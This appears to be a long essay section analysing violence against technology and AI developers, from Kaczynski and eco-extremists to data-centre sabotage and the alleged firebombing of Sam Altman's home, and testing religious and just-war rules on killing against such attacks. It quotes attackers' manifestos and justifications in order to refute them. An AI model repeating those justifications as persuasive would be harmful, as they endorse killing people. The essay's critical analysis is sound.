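People who have attacked scientists, executives or power lines have seldom worked through all five premises, but many have left letters or manifestos explaining why they acted. Most rely on one of two arguments. The *megamachine argument* is that technology forms a single system that enslaves people or destroys nature, so all of it must be destroyed. The *extinction argument* is that AI in particular will kill everyone, so somebody must stop the people building it. Attackers have used the megamachine argument to justify violence for much longer.

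### Kaczynski's manifesto

Besides the three people he killed, Theodore Kaczynski injured 23 in a campaign that began in 1978, as Lubrano recounts in *War Against Technology* (2026). In 1995 The Washington Post printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he offered to stop killing in return. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need to set themselves goals that take real effort, and to reach some of them on their own. Kaczynski calls this the "power process".
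2. Industrial society feeds and houses people who obey its rules, but leaves the important decisions to large organisations. People try to make up for the loss with hobbies and careers, and many become bored, anxious or depressed.
3. Nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw out the bad. Modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing, and on an economy rich enough to pay for them.
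4. Each advance looks attractive by itself, but together they reduce freedom. At first nobody needed a car, but then cities spread out until many people could not get to work without one.
5. Reform therefore cannot restore freedom, and the whole system has to collapse. The larger it grows, the more harm its collapse will do, so it had better collapse soon.

Kaczynski thought people would let computers make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect machines to rebel or people to surrender to them deliberately. The computer scientist Bill Joy came across this passage in a book by Ray Kurzweil. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Joy wrote that he saw some merit in the reasoning, although Kaczynski had gravely injured a friend of his. Joy rejected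 Kaczynski's violence and argued that scientists should agree to give up the most dangerous research.

Kaczynski's worst mistake is to treat technology as all or nothing. Technologies depend on one another, but people can still remove some of them. Governments banned lead in petrol and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and cars, refrigerators and hospitals kept working. Kaczynski could correctly answer that industry found substitutes and kept growing, but this shows only that people wanted the growth, not that they could not give up a particular technology.

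Kaczynski's remedy would also kill a vast number of people. He conceded that many would die in a sudden collapse, because the world could not feed itself without advanced technology, but replied that the system might cause even more suffering if it survived. Crops grown with synthetic fertiliser feed roughly half the world's population, or about four billion people. Kaczynski was only guessing that the alternative was worse, and anyone who proposes to risk that many lives needs strong evidence.

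He wrote that the public would soon have forgotten his ideas if he had merely published them, and that to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people". He did not claim that the murders would bring the system down. He killed people to publicise his ideas, which is not defensive harm, because their deaths removed no threat to anyone.

Kaczynski's murders also make little sense under his own theory. If nobody controls the system, killing one person in it will not change its course. His last victim, a timber lobbyist, opened a parcel addressed to the man he had replaced. One clear effect of the publicity was that Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas in the manifesto and alerted the FBI.

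### Later groups in Mexico and Italy

The Mexican eco-extremist group Individualists Tending Toward Wildness took much of its early thinking from Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, it killed a scientist in 2011 and had claimed 48 attacks in several countries before its activity declined. He calls the victim a nanotechnologist, although other accounts call him a biotechnologist. Nanotechnology is engineering on the scale of molecules, and the group's early statements warned that tiny self-copying machines could escape and consume all life on Earth.

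This resembles the extinction argument, with nanotechnology in place of AI. It also shows the risk of killing over a forecast. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the scenario famous, had co-written a 2004 paper arguing that manufacturers would not need to build machines that could get out of control in this way, and nobody has built one since.

The group later gave up Kaczynski's hope of a revolution and described its attacks as revenge on behalf of wild nature. It expected to prevent nothing and saw humanity itself as the enemy, so it couldn't claim to be defending anyone. Its later statements are of little use to a person who wants to justify violence for humanity's sake.

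The Informal Anarchist Federation, an Italian network, claimed to be preventing a disaster when its members wounded the chief executive of a nuclear engineering group in 2012. In a letter, they predicted that an accident like Fukushima would kill people in Europe. But Italians had already acted on that fear peacefully in a June 2011 referendum, when about 94% of those who voted rejected a return to nuclear power. The vote did not close the company, which also worked abroad, but the attackers could hardly say that nobody would listen.

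### Data centres and power cables

More recent attackers have mentioned AI by name. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data-centre campus in Meudon, France. In a statement that Lubrano summarises, the cell accused the company behind the site of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying it worked with the makers of AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza.

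That is a complaint about what armies and governments do with AI, and the company could in principle resolve it by changing its customers. Lubrano connects it to the wider anarchist fear of rule by a technical elite, which would remain whoever the customers were. Even if the accusation was accurate, a half-built data centre is many steps away from any weapon. The cell relied on the same stretched idea of responsibility that would make Lazar's gunsmith a target.

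In January 2026 an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility. It said it wanted to protect the Earth and its inhabitants by disrupting the fossil fuel industry and data centres, whose demand for electricity is rising because of AI. But the attack left some of those inhabitants without heat and light in midwinter, and few of them can have had anything to do with building AI.

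Earlier attacks on electricity supplies also affected people who were not their targets. In Grenoble in 2022, anarchists opposed to two companies in the microchip industry cut off power to thousands of people. An attack on a technology park in Berlin in 2025 left tens of thousands of households without power for days. Even someone who believed the companies were legitimate targets would have to justify cutting off everyone else on the network.

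The attackers could call this harm a lesser evil only if it achieved something much more valuable. The Volcano Group's best-known action, in 2024, stopped production at a car factory near Berlin for several days, and the owner estimated its losses at several hundred million euros. The factory then reopened, and sabotage on this scale does not bring the end of industrial society any closer.

Kaczynski still has admirers. On April 3, 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. Lubrano reports that the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and called for the destruction of modern technological society. The number of followers does not show how many people agree with him, since many may have followed the account for other reasons.

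### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A week after the arrest in Rome, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the company's headquarters later that morning. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In the federal *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent alleges that the defendant attacked the house at about 3:37 a.m. and set the top of a driveway gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m., the agent alleges, the defendant struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

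The police found a document on him in three parts, and the FBI believes he wrote it:

- **"Your Last Warning"** states that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. It lists executives, board members and investors at AI companies. He writes that if he is going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".
- **"Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction"** discusses the danger that AI poses to humanity.
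- **A letter to Altman** tells him that if he survives "by some miracle", Moreno-Gama would take it as a sign from the divine that Altman should redeem himself.

He also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that he asked others to join his movement.

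### What the accused said in January

Moreno-Gama had talked to journalists less than three months earlier. The makers of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, noticed him on an online forum called Stop AI, where he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. His username was Butlerian Jihad, after the revolt against thinking machines in *Dune*. He told one of the podcast's reporters in a private message that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a US health insurance company.

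He then agreed to a remote interview, which the podcast's newsletter, longviewinvestigations, describes. He was 19, worked part-time and attended a community college. He had started watching political videos on YouTube before he was a teenager, moving from the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and later found videos about the dangers of AI. He credited Eliezer Yudkowsky and two other campaigners, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, with convincing him. He thought that their arguments made sense and that their opponents usually had no good reply. (Yudkowsky condemned the attack, and campaigners' responsibility for how people act on their warnings is a separate question.)

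The interviewer asked whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary. After a long pause, Moreno-Gama declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent". He said he disagreed with what Mangione had done, but found it interesting that so many people could excuse it.

His reason for saying no was that killing Altman would not achieve much, and he did not say it would be wrong. Someone who holds back only for that reason may stop holding back once he thinks of a way for a killing to achieve more.

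"One person" could mean one victim, whom the company would replace, or one attacker acting alone. A campaign that many people joined would seem to solve both problems, and the document suggests this was the way he had in mind. That may be why he wrote about setting an example. The attack's value would then lie mainly in the people it inspired.

A little arithmetic shows how much imitation this plan would need. Suppose each attack inspires an average of half an attack, so that every two attacks lead to one more. The expected total from a single attack is:

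1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2 attacks

If each attack inspired an average of 0.9 more, the total would be 10. An industry with thousands of researchers could survive ten attacks, and it would protect its staff much better after the first few. The violence would keep going only if each attack inspired at least one more, and the result would then be the war that de Garis predicted. Moreno-Gama doubted he would have many imitators. When the interviewer asked whether others wanted to see violence against AI's creators, he said some might feel that way, but "not too many people would do it".

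Setting an example also proves less than he seems to have thought. By risking prison, an attacker can show that he is sincere, as Kaczynski was, but people who doubt that AI will cause extinction usually think the forecast is mistaken, not that everyone who fears it is lying.

### The defence's account and the state of the case

After Moreno-Gama's first court appearance in April, his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Ward told reporters that day that Moreno-Gama had no desire to harm anyone and had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI, Newsday (2026) reported.

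At a bail hearing that month, Ward said Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. Prosecutors replied that he had planned the attack for weeks and driven from Texas to carry it out, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody to protect the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He faced eight state charges, including two of attempted murder.

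The two federal charges are attempted destruction of property, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and possession of an unregistered weapon, which carries a maximum of 10. The U.S. Department of Justice said in April that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for *diversion*, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI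 CEO's SF home* (2026).

The January interview does not show whether he was ill in April. The interviewer found him earnest and cogent, but a journalist cannot diagnose someone over a video call, and psychosis can develop in weeks. Planning does not rule out psychosis either, since people with delusions can plan carefully.

If the defence is right, the attack is weaker evidence of what fear of extinction leads people to do. Many people have heard the same arguments from the same campaigners and hurt nobody, and illness might explain why one of them acted differently. But illness would not make his written reasons, or any other attacker's, better or worse. Kaczynski's lawyers also wanted to present him as mentally ill, and he pleaded guilty in 1998 partly to stop them, because he wanted people to take his ideas seriously.

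### Lubrano's explanation

Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, divides attacks like these into those on people and those on infrastructure, because attackers expect the two to work in different ways.

Attacks on people are meant to set an example. Nineteenth-century anarchists called this "propaganda of the deed". They believed a dramatic act would show others that they could strike at the powerful and inspire them to do it too. Moreno-Gama expressed almost exactly this idea in his line about leading by example. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) notes that Moreno-Gama was reportedly inspired by Mangione, and that some people online responded to his attack by calling for more.

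Lubrano also cites research on why attackers choose executives. When an automated system costs someone a job or a benefit, it is often hard to tell who made the decision. Angry people may then turn on whoever is most visible. This helps explain the choice of a famous chief executive, but it is also a reason to distrust that choice, because the most visible person is not necessarily the one responsible.

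Propaganda of the deed has a poor record even by the standards of its supporters. Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881 in the hope of starting an uprising. No uprising followed, and his son dropped a plan for modest political reform and strengthened the police. Anarchists killed a French president, an Italian king and an American president between 1894 and 1901, and all three countries kept their systems of government.

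Attackers of infrastructure believe that technological civilisation cannot survive without the power grid and data centres, so enough damage to them will bring down the rest. Lubrano calls this reasoning *accelerationist* because the attackers want to speed up a collapse they consider necessary or inevitable. But operators respond to sabotage by adding spare capacity and removing weak points, as Lubrano recommends. Attacks that fail to cause a collapse are therefore likely to make later ones less effective.

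According to Lubrano, a sense of apocalyptic urgency connects both kinds of attack. An attacker who believes catastrophe is close feels unable to wait for a court or an election. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* draws the same comparison with movements that expect the end of the world, and argues that almost any act can seem justified to someone who sincerely believes a technology will wipe out humanity. It adds that few people hold this belief intensely enough to kill for it.

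Urgency explains why attackers dismiss slower methods, but it cannot fully explain the attacks, because millions of people fear for the future without attacking anyone. A sense of helplessness may also matter. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) describes how talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. On this view, a company that tells the public nothing can stop AI puts its own staff in more danger.

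Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* describes anti-technology extremism as an outlook whose ultimate goal is to eradicate technology, a description that fits Moreno-Gama only in part. He feared one technology that did not yet exist, and nothing he is known to have said suggests that he objected to electricity or medicine. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from a research network on online extremism, avoids this problem by using a scale that runs from people who want to destroy the entire industrial system to people who use violence because of concerns about AI alone.

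The broader category is useful to people who protect possible targets, because a laboratory guard needs to know about both kinds of attacker. It is less useful for judging the attackers' arguments. Someone could talk a follower of the extinction argument out of violence by showing that a treaty would prevent the disaster, but a treaty that left the rest of industry running would not persuade a follower of Kaczynski.

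### No complete record

Nobody knows how many anti-technology attacks there have been. Lubrano warns that no comprehensive database exists, and that existing databases list many cases under headings such as "left-wing", "anarchist" or "right-wing". Researchers have often classed Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Far-right extremists have attacked mobile phone masts in several countries, so a researcher who looked only at anarchists would miss those attacks.

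The gap weakens Lubrano's claim that this violence is escalating. He cites a striking series of incidents from late 2025 and early 2026, but without a count for earlier years it is hard to tell how much of the rise is real and how much comes from closer attention. He acknowledges that the eco-extremist attacks in Latin America seem to have declined.

Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of the terrorist attacks that Europol recorded in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, counting foiled and failed ones. These figures cover every cause that such groups fight for, so they don't show how many attacks were motivated by opposition to AI. The total also changes from year to year, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Lubrano adds that most left-wing and anarchist attacks damage property and seldom cause casualties, and that jihadist and right-wing terrorism is far deadlier.

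### Incidents that fit neither argument

The Zizians are the hardest group to classify. HSToday mentions them in connection with anti-technology extremism. This small American group grew out of California circles that discussed AI risk, and it combined fear of AI with militant veganism and unusual theories about the mind. News reports link the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025: two of its own associates, a landlord, the parents of one associate and a US border agent. None of the six was an AI developer, so there is little reason to count the violence as an attack on AI.

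Local disputes over data centres usually have simpler causes, such as electricity bills, water and noise. On April 6, 2026, somebody fired shots at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis, reportedly because of a planned data centre. Lubrano includes the shooting in his timeline but thinks it had no connection to an established ideology or network. The attacker may have wanted only to keep the data centre out of the neighbourhood, without opposing AI itself.

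Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that local officials elsewhere have received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. A threat to an official is serious, but an arrest at a meeting is not evidence of terrorism, or even of violence. Lubrano says much of the opposition to data centres is peaceful and concerns their social and environmental harms.

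In other cases, the choice of target leaves the motive unclear. Demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu in 2025, but it was not an AI facility, and The Soufan Center (2025) groups the protests with others driven by inequality, corruption and unemployment. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. He links the incident to anxiety about an AI doomsday, which suggests the extinction argument as a motive, but someone who wanted to bring down the whole technological system could have written the same slogan.

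### Whether any attack had a religious motive

No known attack has been based on a religious objection to digital minds. The attackers wrote about freedom, nature, war, surveillance and extinction, but none argued that engineers were usurping God's role or that machines must not be made in the likeness of a human mind.

Moreno-Gama talked about extinction when he explained his fear of AI, although his case looks the most religious of the attackers' cases. His username refers to a holy war, but the interviewer took it to mean that he was a fan of *Dune*. His letter mentions a sign from the divine, but the sign concerned whether Altman would survive and repent. His lawyer told the court that churches in Texas and California supported him. That support shows that people there care about him, but not that they share his views.

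The Mexican eco-extremists' beliefs were more plainly religious. In some later statements, they invoked ancient gods and the spirits of nature. But they opposed civilisation as a whole, and would have hated a dam or a motorway as much as a conscious computer.

The records are incomplete, so a religious attack on AI may have gone unnoticed or been recorded under another heading. This is unlikely for a major attack, because people who attack to set an example want others to know why. An attacker who believed he was punishing a sin against God would have had strong reason to say so publicly.

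## Religious rules on killing, applied to AI developers

No known attacker has argued from a religious objection to AI, but a frightened believer might look to religion for permission to kill. The major traditions offer very little such permission. While most of the secular premises about defensive harm depend on how AI will turn out, some religious rules forbid killing a developer no matter how likely the disaster is.

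### Aquinas on intention and authority

Thomas Aquinas set out the most influential Christian rules on killing in *Homicide* (*Summa Theologiae* II-II, question 64). He treats self-defence separately from the killing of wrongdoers.

In article 7 Aquinas argues that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who fights off an attacker may intend to save his own life, while the attacker's death falls outside his intention. The defender must use no more violence than he needs, and as a private person he may not intend to kill. Černý notes that scholars dispute what Aquinas meant by "outside the intention". He may have meant that a defender must never choose a lethal blow, or only that the defender must not want the death for its own sake. Neither reading justifies going to a developer's home to kill him, because a developer who is asleep or eating dinner is not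 using force.

An attacker might prefer article 2, where Aquinas says a community may kill a man who gravely endangers it, much as a surgeon cuts off a diseased limb. He adds that a sinner falls away from human dignity. The Catholic Church now rejects that view, and in 2018 it revised its catechism to oppose the death penalty on the ground that people keep their dignity even after very serious crimes. Aquinas himself, in article 3, allows only rulers to do this killing, because the community's safety is in their care. He also requires a public judgment first, because wicked people have the same nature as good ones. A private person may serve the common good only in ways that harm nobody.

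One objection to the comparison with surgery is that a bystander may have to cut off a crushed leg if no surgeon can come. But anyone can see that the leg is crushed, whereas experts disagree about whether AI will kill anybody. Greater disagreement among them strengthens the case for a public judgment.

Aquinas argues that even rulers should sometimes refrain from killing the wicked. In one of Jesus's parables, a farmer forbids his servants to pull up the weeds in case they uproot the wheat as well. Aquinas takes this to mean that rulers should spare the wicked when they are hidden among good people, or have so many followers that killing them would endanger the good. In an AI company, the good people at risk would include the safety researchers.

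Some of what Aquinas says counts against developers. In article 8 he holds that someone who causes a death through lack of care is guilty of homicide, even if he never meant to hurt anyone. A developer whose carelessness killed people could be guilty of this, and so could an arsonist who meant only to frighten a developer but killed a child asleep upstairs. Their guilt would be a reason for a court to act, but it would not authorise a private citizen to kill them.

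Aquinas makes one dangerous exception when he says that a person who kills at God's command does not sin. He excuses Samson, who brought a building down on himself and his enemies, because the Holy Spirit had secretly told him to. An attacker could claim to have received a similar command, and Question 64 contains no test for telling a real command from an imagined one. The usual Christian reply is that if a private message tells someone to commit murder, that is good evidence it did not come from God.

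### The just-war conditions

In question 40, Aquinas requires three things of a just war: a ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention. Later Christian writers added conditions for governments to meet, but a believer who sees himself as fighting a war for humanity should be willing to meet them too.

| Condition | Would killing a developer at home meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Legitimate authority | No. A private person has none |
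| Just cause | Possibly, if AI really threatens everyone's life |
| Right intention | Doubtful, if the killer wants revenge or publicity |
| Last resort | No, while lawful campaigns can still succeed |
| Reasonable hope of success | No, because the company would appoint someone else |
| Proportionality | No, if the killing leaves the danger as it was or makes it worse |
| Protection of noncombatants | Doubtful. A developer is a civilian, and family members may be in the house |

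The first unmet condition is authority. A frightened person could dispute most of the answers on the other conditions by predicting a worse outcome, but a private citizen would still lack public authority, even if they knew for certain that AI would kill everyone.

Christians also appeal to the rule that people may not do evil so that good may come of it. The rule comes from Romans 3:8, where Saint Paul rejects as slander the accusation that he taught the opposite. Aquinas applies it to people who consider suicide because they fear they will sin later. He says that no one may do evil to prevent other evils, "especially lesser and less certain evils". Human extinction is less certain than a murder committed to prevent it, though it would not be a lesser evil. The word "especially" implies that the rule would hold even if extinction were certain.

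However, Romans 3:8 cannot by itself show that killing a developer is evil. Aquinas approved of some executions, and an attacker will say that he is doing justice. The rule becomes useful once it is established that the killing would be wrong because the attacker lacks the authority to kill. It then rules out the defense that the killing, though wrong, is justified because it would save eight billion lives.

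### Pope Leo on force

In the fifth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo writes that people have too often used just-war theory to justify any kind of war and that the theory "is now outdated", although he keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* considers this a predictable development of what he has said since his election, not a radical shift. According to USCCB's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* (2026), he regards dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness as more effective than force, and he says force reflects "a relational poverty".

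Catholic leaders still use the old just-war conditions. Letters from Leo's *Disarm AI* reports that Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington judged the US war on Iran "not morally legitimate" because it lacked a just cause and a right intention. The theory's decline would not help justify an attack on AI developers, because self-defence in the strictest sense permits force only against an attack in progress.

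Leo's call to "disarm" AI does not support sabotage either, since he meant freeing it from ways of thinking that make it a tool of domination, exclusion or death. He has also called for disarming speech, telling journalists four days after his election in May 2025, "Let us disarm words and we will help to disarm the world." A Catholic who took this advice could still call a company reckless, but could not describe its employees as an enemy to destroy.

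### Christians who refuse all killing

Mennonites descend from the Anabaptists, a radical wing of the Protestant Reformation. The *Schleitheim Confession*, which a group of Anabaptists adopted in 1527, says that God ordained the sword for rulers to use, but "outside the perfection of Christ". It allowed Christians to expel a sinner from the congregation, but not to kill anyone or serve as magistrates. A Mennonite who followed this rule could not kill an AI developer even if a government ordered it.

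Mennonites still tell the story of Dirk Willems, a Dutch Anabaptist who escaped from prison in 1569 and fled across a frozen pond. When his pursuer fell through the ice, Willems turned back and saved him. The authorities arrested Willems and burned him to death.

In January 1661 a small Christian group called the Fifth Monarchists staged an armed rising in London to bring on the end of the world and set up the kingdom of Christ. The government arrested thousands of Quakers, although they had taken no part. Quaker leaders then wrote their best-known statement against violence, a declaration telling King Charles II that they rejected "all outward wars and strife and fightings with outward weapons", whatever the purpose. The Quakers also hoped for Christ's kingdom, but they did not believe that weapons could establish it.

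Critics of pacifism point out that Willems gave up only his own life, while a pacifist who refuses to stop a killer may be giving up other people's. Pacifists reply that they are allowed to block a doorway or put themselves in danger, and that God does not require them to prevent every evil by any means. Many people would find this reply hard to accept if a single shot would certainly save a city. But shooting a developer would probably save no one, so a pacifist gives up very little by refusing.

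### Islamic and Buddhist rules

Verse 5:32 of the Quran says that killing one person is like killing all mankind and saving one life is like saving all mankind. It makes exceptions for killing as a punishment for murder or "corruption in the land". An attacker might accuse AI developers of such corruption, but Muslim jurists generally leave the punishment of these crimes to rulers and courts.

Muslims also have a duty to forbid wrong. According to a saying of the Prophet Muhammad in the collection *Sahih Muslim*, anyone who sees a wrong should change it with his hand, or failing that with his tongue, or failing that in his heart. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) limited this duty to wrongs that are happening now. If a man has finished drinking wine, only the authorities may punish him, and if he plans to drink tonight, others may only advise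 him against it. Al-Ghazali also required that the act be plainly wrong, not something on which qualified scholars disagree.

An attack on a developer would break both limits, because the harm is in the future and experts dispute whether it will happen. Al-Ghazali was less strict than Aquinas about authority. He allowed ordinary Muslims to use some force against wrongdoing, and even to gather armed helpers without a ruler's permission, though other scholars rejected this. For his followers, the decisive objection to an attack would therefore be that no undisputed wrong is taking place.

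Buddhists have a still broader rule. The *Dhammapada*, a collection of sayings attributed to the Buddha, says that because everyone fears death, people should neither kill nor cause others to kill. Under the monastic code, a monk who deliberately kills a human being, or arranges for someone else to do it, permanently loses his place in the order.

The *Skill in Means Sutra*, a text of the later Mahayana tradition, contains a famous exception to the rule against killing. A ship's captain learns from sea gods in a dream that a robber on board is going to murder 500 merchants. If he warns the merchants, they will kill the robber and suffer for it in hell. If he does nothing, the robber will murder them and suffer in hell for far longer. So the captain kills the robber out of compassion for everyone on board, including the robber, and is willing to go to hell for it.

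The captain knows what the robber intends because gods have told him, and he knows that killing the robber will save the merchants. Someone who believes that a few developers are about to kill everyone could be tempted to apply the story to them, but would have neither kind of knowledge. The developers have no wish to kill anyone, and if one were killed, colleagues would carry on the work. The captain also acts partly to spare the robber the consequences of his crime, a motive that is hard to reconcile with hatred of technology executives.

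### The killing of abortion doctors

The closest historical parallel comes from the United States, where opponents of abortion killed several people in the 1990s. *The Legality and Morality of Using Deadly Force to Protect Unborn Children* (Rice and Tuskey, 1995) describes two attacks in Pensacola, Florida. Michael Griffin shot and killed a doctor outside a clinic in March 1993. In July 1994, Paul Hill killed another doctor and the man escorting him, and wounded the escort's wife. A Florida court sentenced Hill to death.

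Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, argued that people may use the same force to protect an unborn child as to protect a born one. Most people think it permissible to shoot a gunman who is about to kill a child in a playground. If a fetus has the same right to life, and a doctor is about to kill it, Hill's conclusion seems to follow.

Some of Hill's opponents saw considerable force in this reasoning. EWTN's *Can the Killing of Abortionists Be Justified?* argues that American law should regard the unborn child as a person, and that if it did, the ordinary right to defend others would let people defend that child. In *Killing Abortionists*, a First Things symposium by Alvare, Arkes and colleagues, the legal scholar Hadley Arkes asked whether journalists would have written about "religious zealots" if Jews had killed guards on their way to work at Auschwitz. He thought that Hill's act and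 an abortion were not morally equivalent. Arkes still urged restraint, because the public would see only lawless killing and others might copy it.

Most of the other contributors rejected Hill's argument outright, and several used Aquinas's rules to do so. Helen Alvare, who worked for the Catholic bishops, wrote that Christians may defend another person's life but "may not intend to kill". Richard Land, a Southern Baptist, wrote that only governments may carry out premeditated killing. Cardinal John O'Connor cited Romans 3:8 and asked where the violence would end, since a clinic's guards could justly fire back. Frederica Mathewes-Green, who worked for an anti-abortion women's group, said Hill had lain in wait for a stranger whom someone else would soon replace.

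Bernard Nathanson, a former abortion doctor, accepted more of Hill's argument than they did. He thought Hill could rightly have used lethal force if he had caught the doctor starting an abortion and nothing else would have stopped the abortion. But he condemned Hill for acting as judge and executioner in a country where courts and legislatures were still open to him. Ann Scheidler, of the Pro-Life Action League, added that nobody could be sure what a doctor would do on a particular day. She knew of doctors who had gone into their clinics one morning to clear out their desks and quit.

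Anti-abortion organisations mostly took the same side. American Right to Life's *Abortion Vigilante Worksheet* allows civilians to use lethal force against an imminent threat to innocent life, but only if less force would not be enough. It condemns both those who kill abortion doctors and those who defend the killings. According to *Shall We Protect the Unborn with Murder?* (1997), most religious leaders think abortion is wrong, and most also think using force to prevent it is unacceptable.

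Critics sometimes accuse these groups of inconsistency, saying that anyone who truly believed abortion was murder would do as Hill did. People who warn about AI face the same accusation. *How Not to Defend the Unborn* (2021) answers that opponents of abortion can hold that defensive violence is sometimes wrong even when it would save innocent people. It also argues that abortion is in some ways like letting someone die who needs one's help to stay alive, and that it is wrong to kill people who kill to avoid giving such help. The first argument also applies to AI developers, but the second does not, because the public does not depend on a developer's body or aid to survive.

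Doctors and developers also both do legal work that customers would pay someone else to do if they stopped, and the attackers in both cases appoint themselves to judge a question that divides the country. Francis Canavan, a Jesuit contributor to the symposium, warned that a law permitting such killings would also let loose animal rights activists, environmentalists and people fed up with environmentalists.

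But in some respects Hill had a stronger case than an attacker of AI developers would. He believed that a particular doctor intended to kill particular children that day. An AI developer doesn't intend to kill anyone, and nobody can say when any deaths would occur. Preventing a doctor from reaching a clinic might at least delay an abortion, whereas killing a developer would save no identifiable person. If Hill broke the rules on imminent danger and last resort, someone who killed a developer would break them more clearly.

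In other respects the AI attacker would have a stronger case than an anti-abortion attacker. Everyone agrees that the people at risk from AI are persons, while the moral status of a fetus is the main dispute over abortion. The AI attacker would also be among those in danger, and the number of possible victims is far larger. These differences matter to someone who counts expected lives saved, but they do not give the attacker the authority that Aquinas requires.

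The political situation differs too. Rice and Tuskey compared politics to the release valve on a pressure cooker, and blamed the Supreme Court for closing it in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which established a constitutional right to abortion. They still concluded that killing abortion doctors was wrong, at least as long as the country had not reached a state of "justified rebellion". No court has taken AI out of politics, and Americans had just voted in the November 2026 elections.

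The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, after opponents of abortion had spent decades winning elections and influencing the choice of judges. Their success shows that a movement can win lawfully even when its cause looks hopeless. But it took 49 years, which will not reassure people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

### Tyrants and Dietrich Bonhoeffer

The German plot to kill Adolf Hitler is the hardest case for a rule against private killing, because hardly anyone blames the plotters. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Lutheran pastor and theologian with pacifist leanings, was connected with the plot. He joined German military intelligence in 1940 and used his position to help the resistance. In 1942 he told an English bishop about the conspiracy. The Gestapo arrested him in April 1943, more than a year before the conspirators' bomb failed to kill Hitler, and the Nazis hanged him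 in April 1945.

It is unclear how far Bonhoeffer supported killing Hitler. Nation, Siegrist and Umbel argue in *Bonhoeffer the Assassin?* (2013) that he took no part in any attempt and never gave up his pacifism. Most biographers think he came to accept that someone had to kill Hitler. In his unfinished *Ethics*, he wrote that a responsible person may have to take on guilt for the sake of others and can then only hope for God's mercy, which implies that even a necessary killing would leave the killer guilty.

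Christians disagreed about killing tyrants long before Hitler. The young Aquinas seemed sympathetic to Cicero's praise for the assassins of Julius Caesar. Later, in *On Kingship*, he wrote that private people should not presume to kill even a tyrant, and that those willing to try are more often wicked than good. In 1415 the Council of Constance condemned the claim that any subject may kill a tyrant. John Calvin, the Protestant reformer, forbade private citizens to rebel but allowed "lower magistrates", officials below the king, to resist him.

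In Alvare and colleagues' symposium, Ronald Sider and Keith Pavlischek used Calvin's distinction against Hill. Hill had no public office and no popular support, and his own church had expelled him. The plotters against Hitler came closer to meeting Calvin's condition, because they included generals and a former mayor of Leipzig and had planned a new government. Calvin's rule would not support a man with a firebomb, though it might support an American state that tried to restrain AI companies when the federal government would not.

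Nathanson mentioned a similar case, the 1942 killing in Prague of Reinhard Heydrich, a chief organiser of the Holocaust. He approved of it because people under Nazi rule had no lawful way to protest. He described the two assassins as acting on their own initiative, but they were soldiers sent by the Czechoslovak government in exile. The Germans took revenge by destroying the village of Lidice and killing its men. Even an authorised killing can bring disaster on the innocent, as Aquinas warned in his discussion of the weeds and the wheat.

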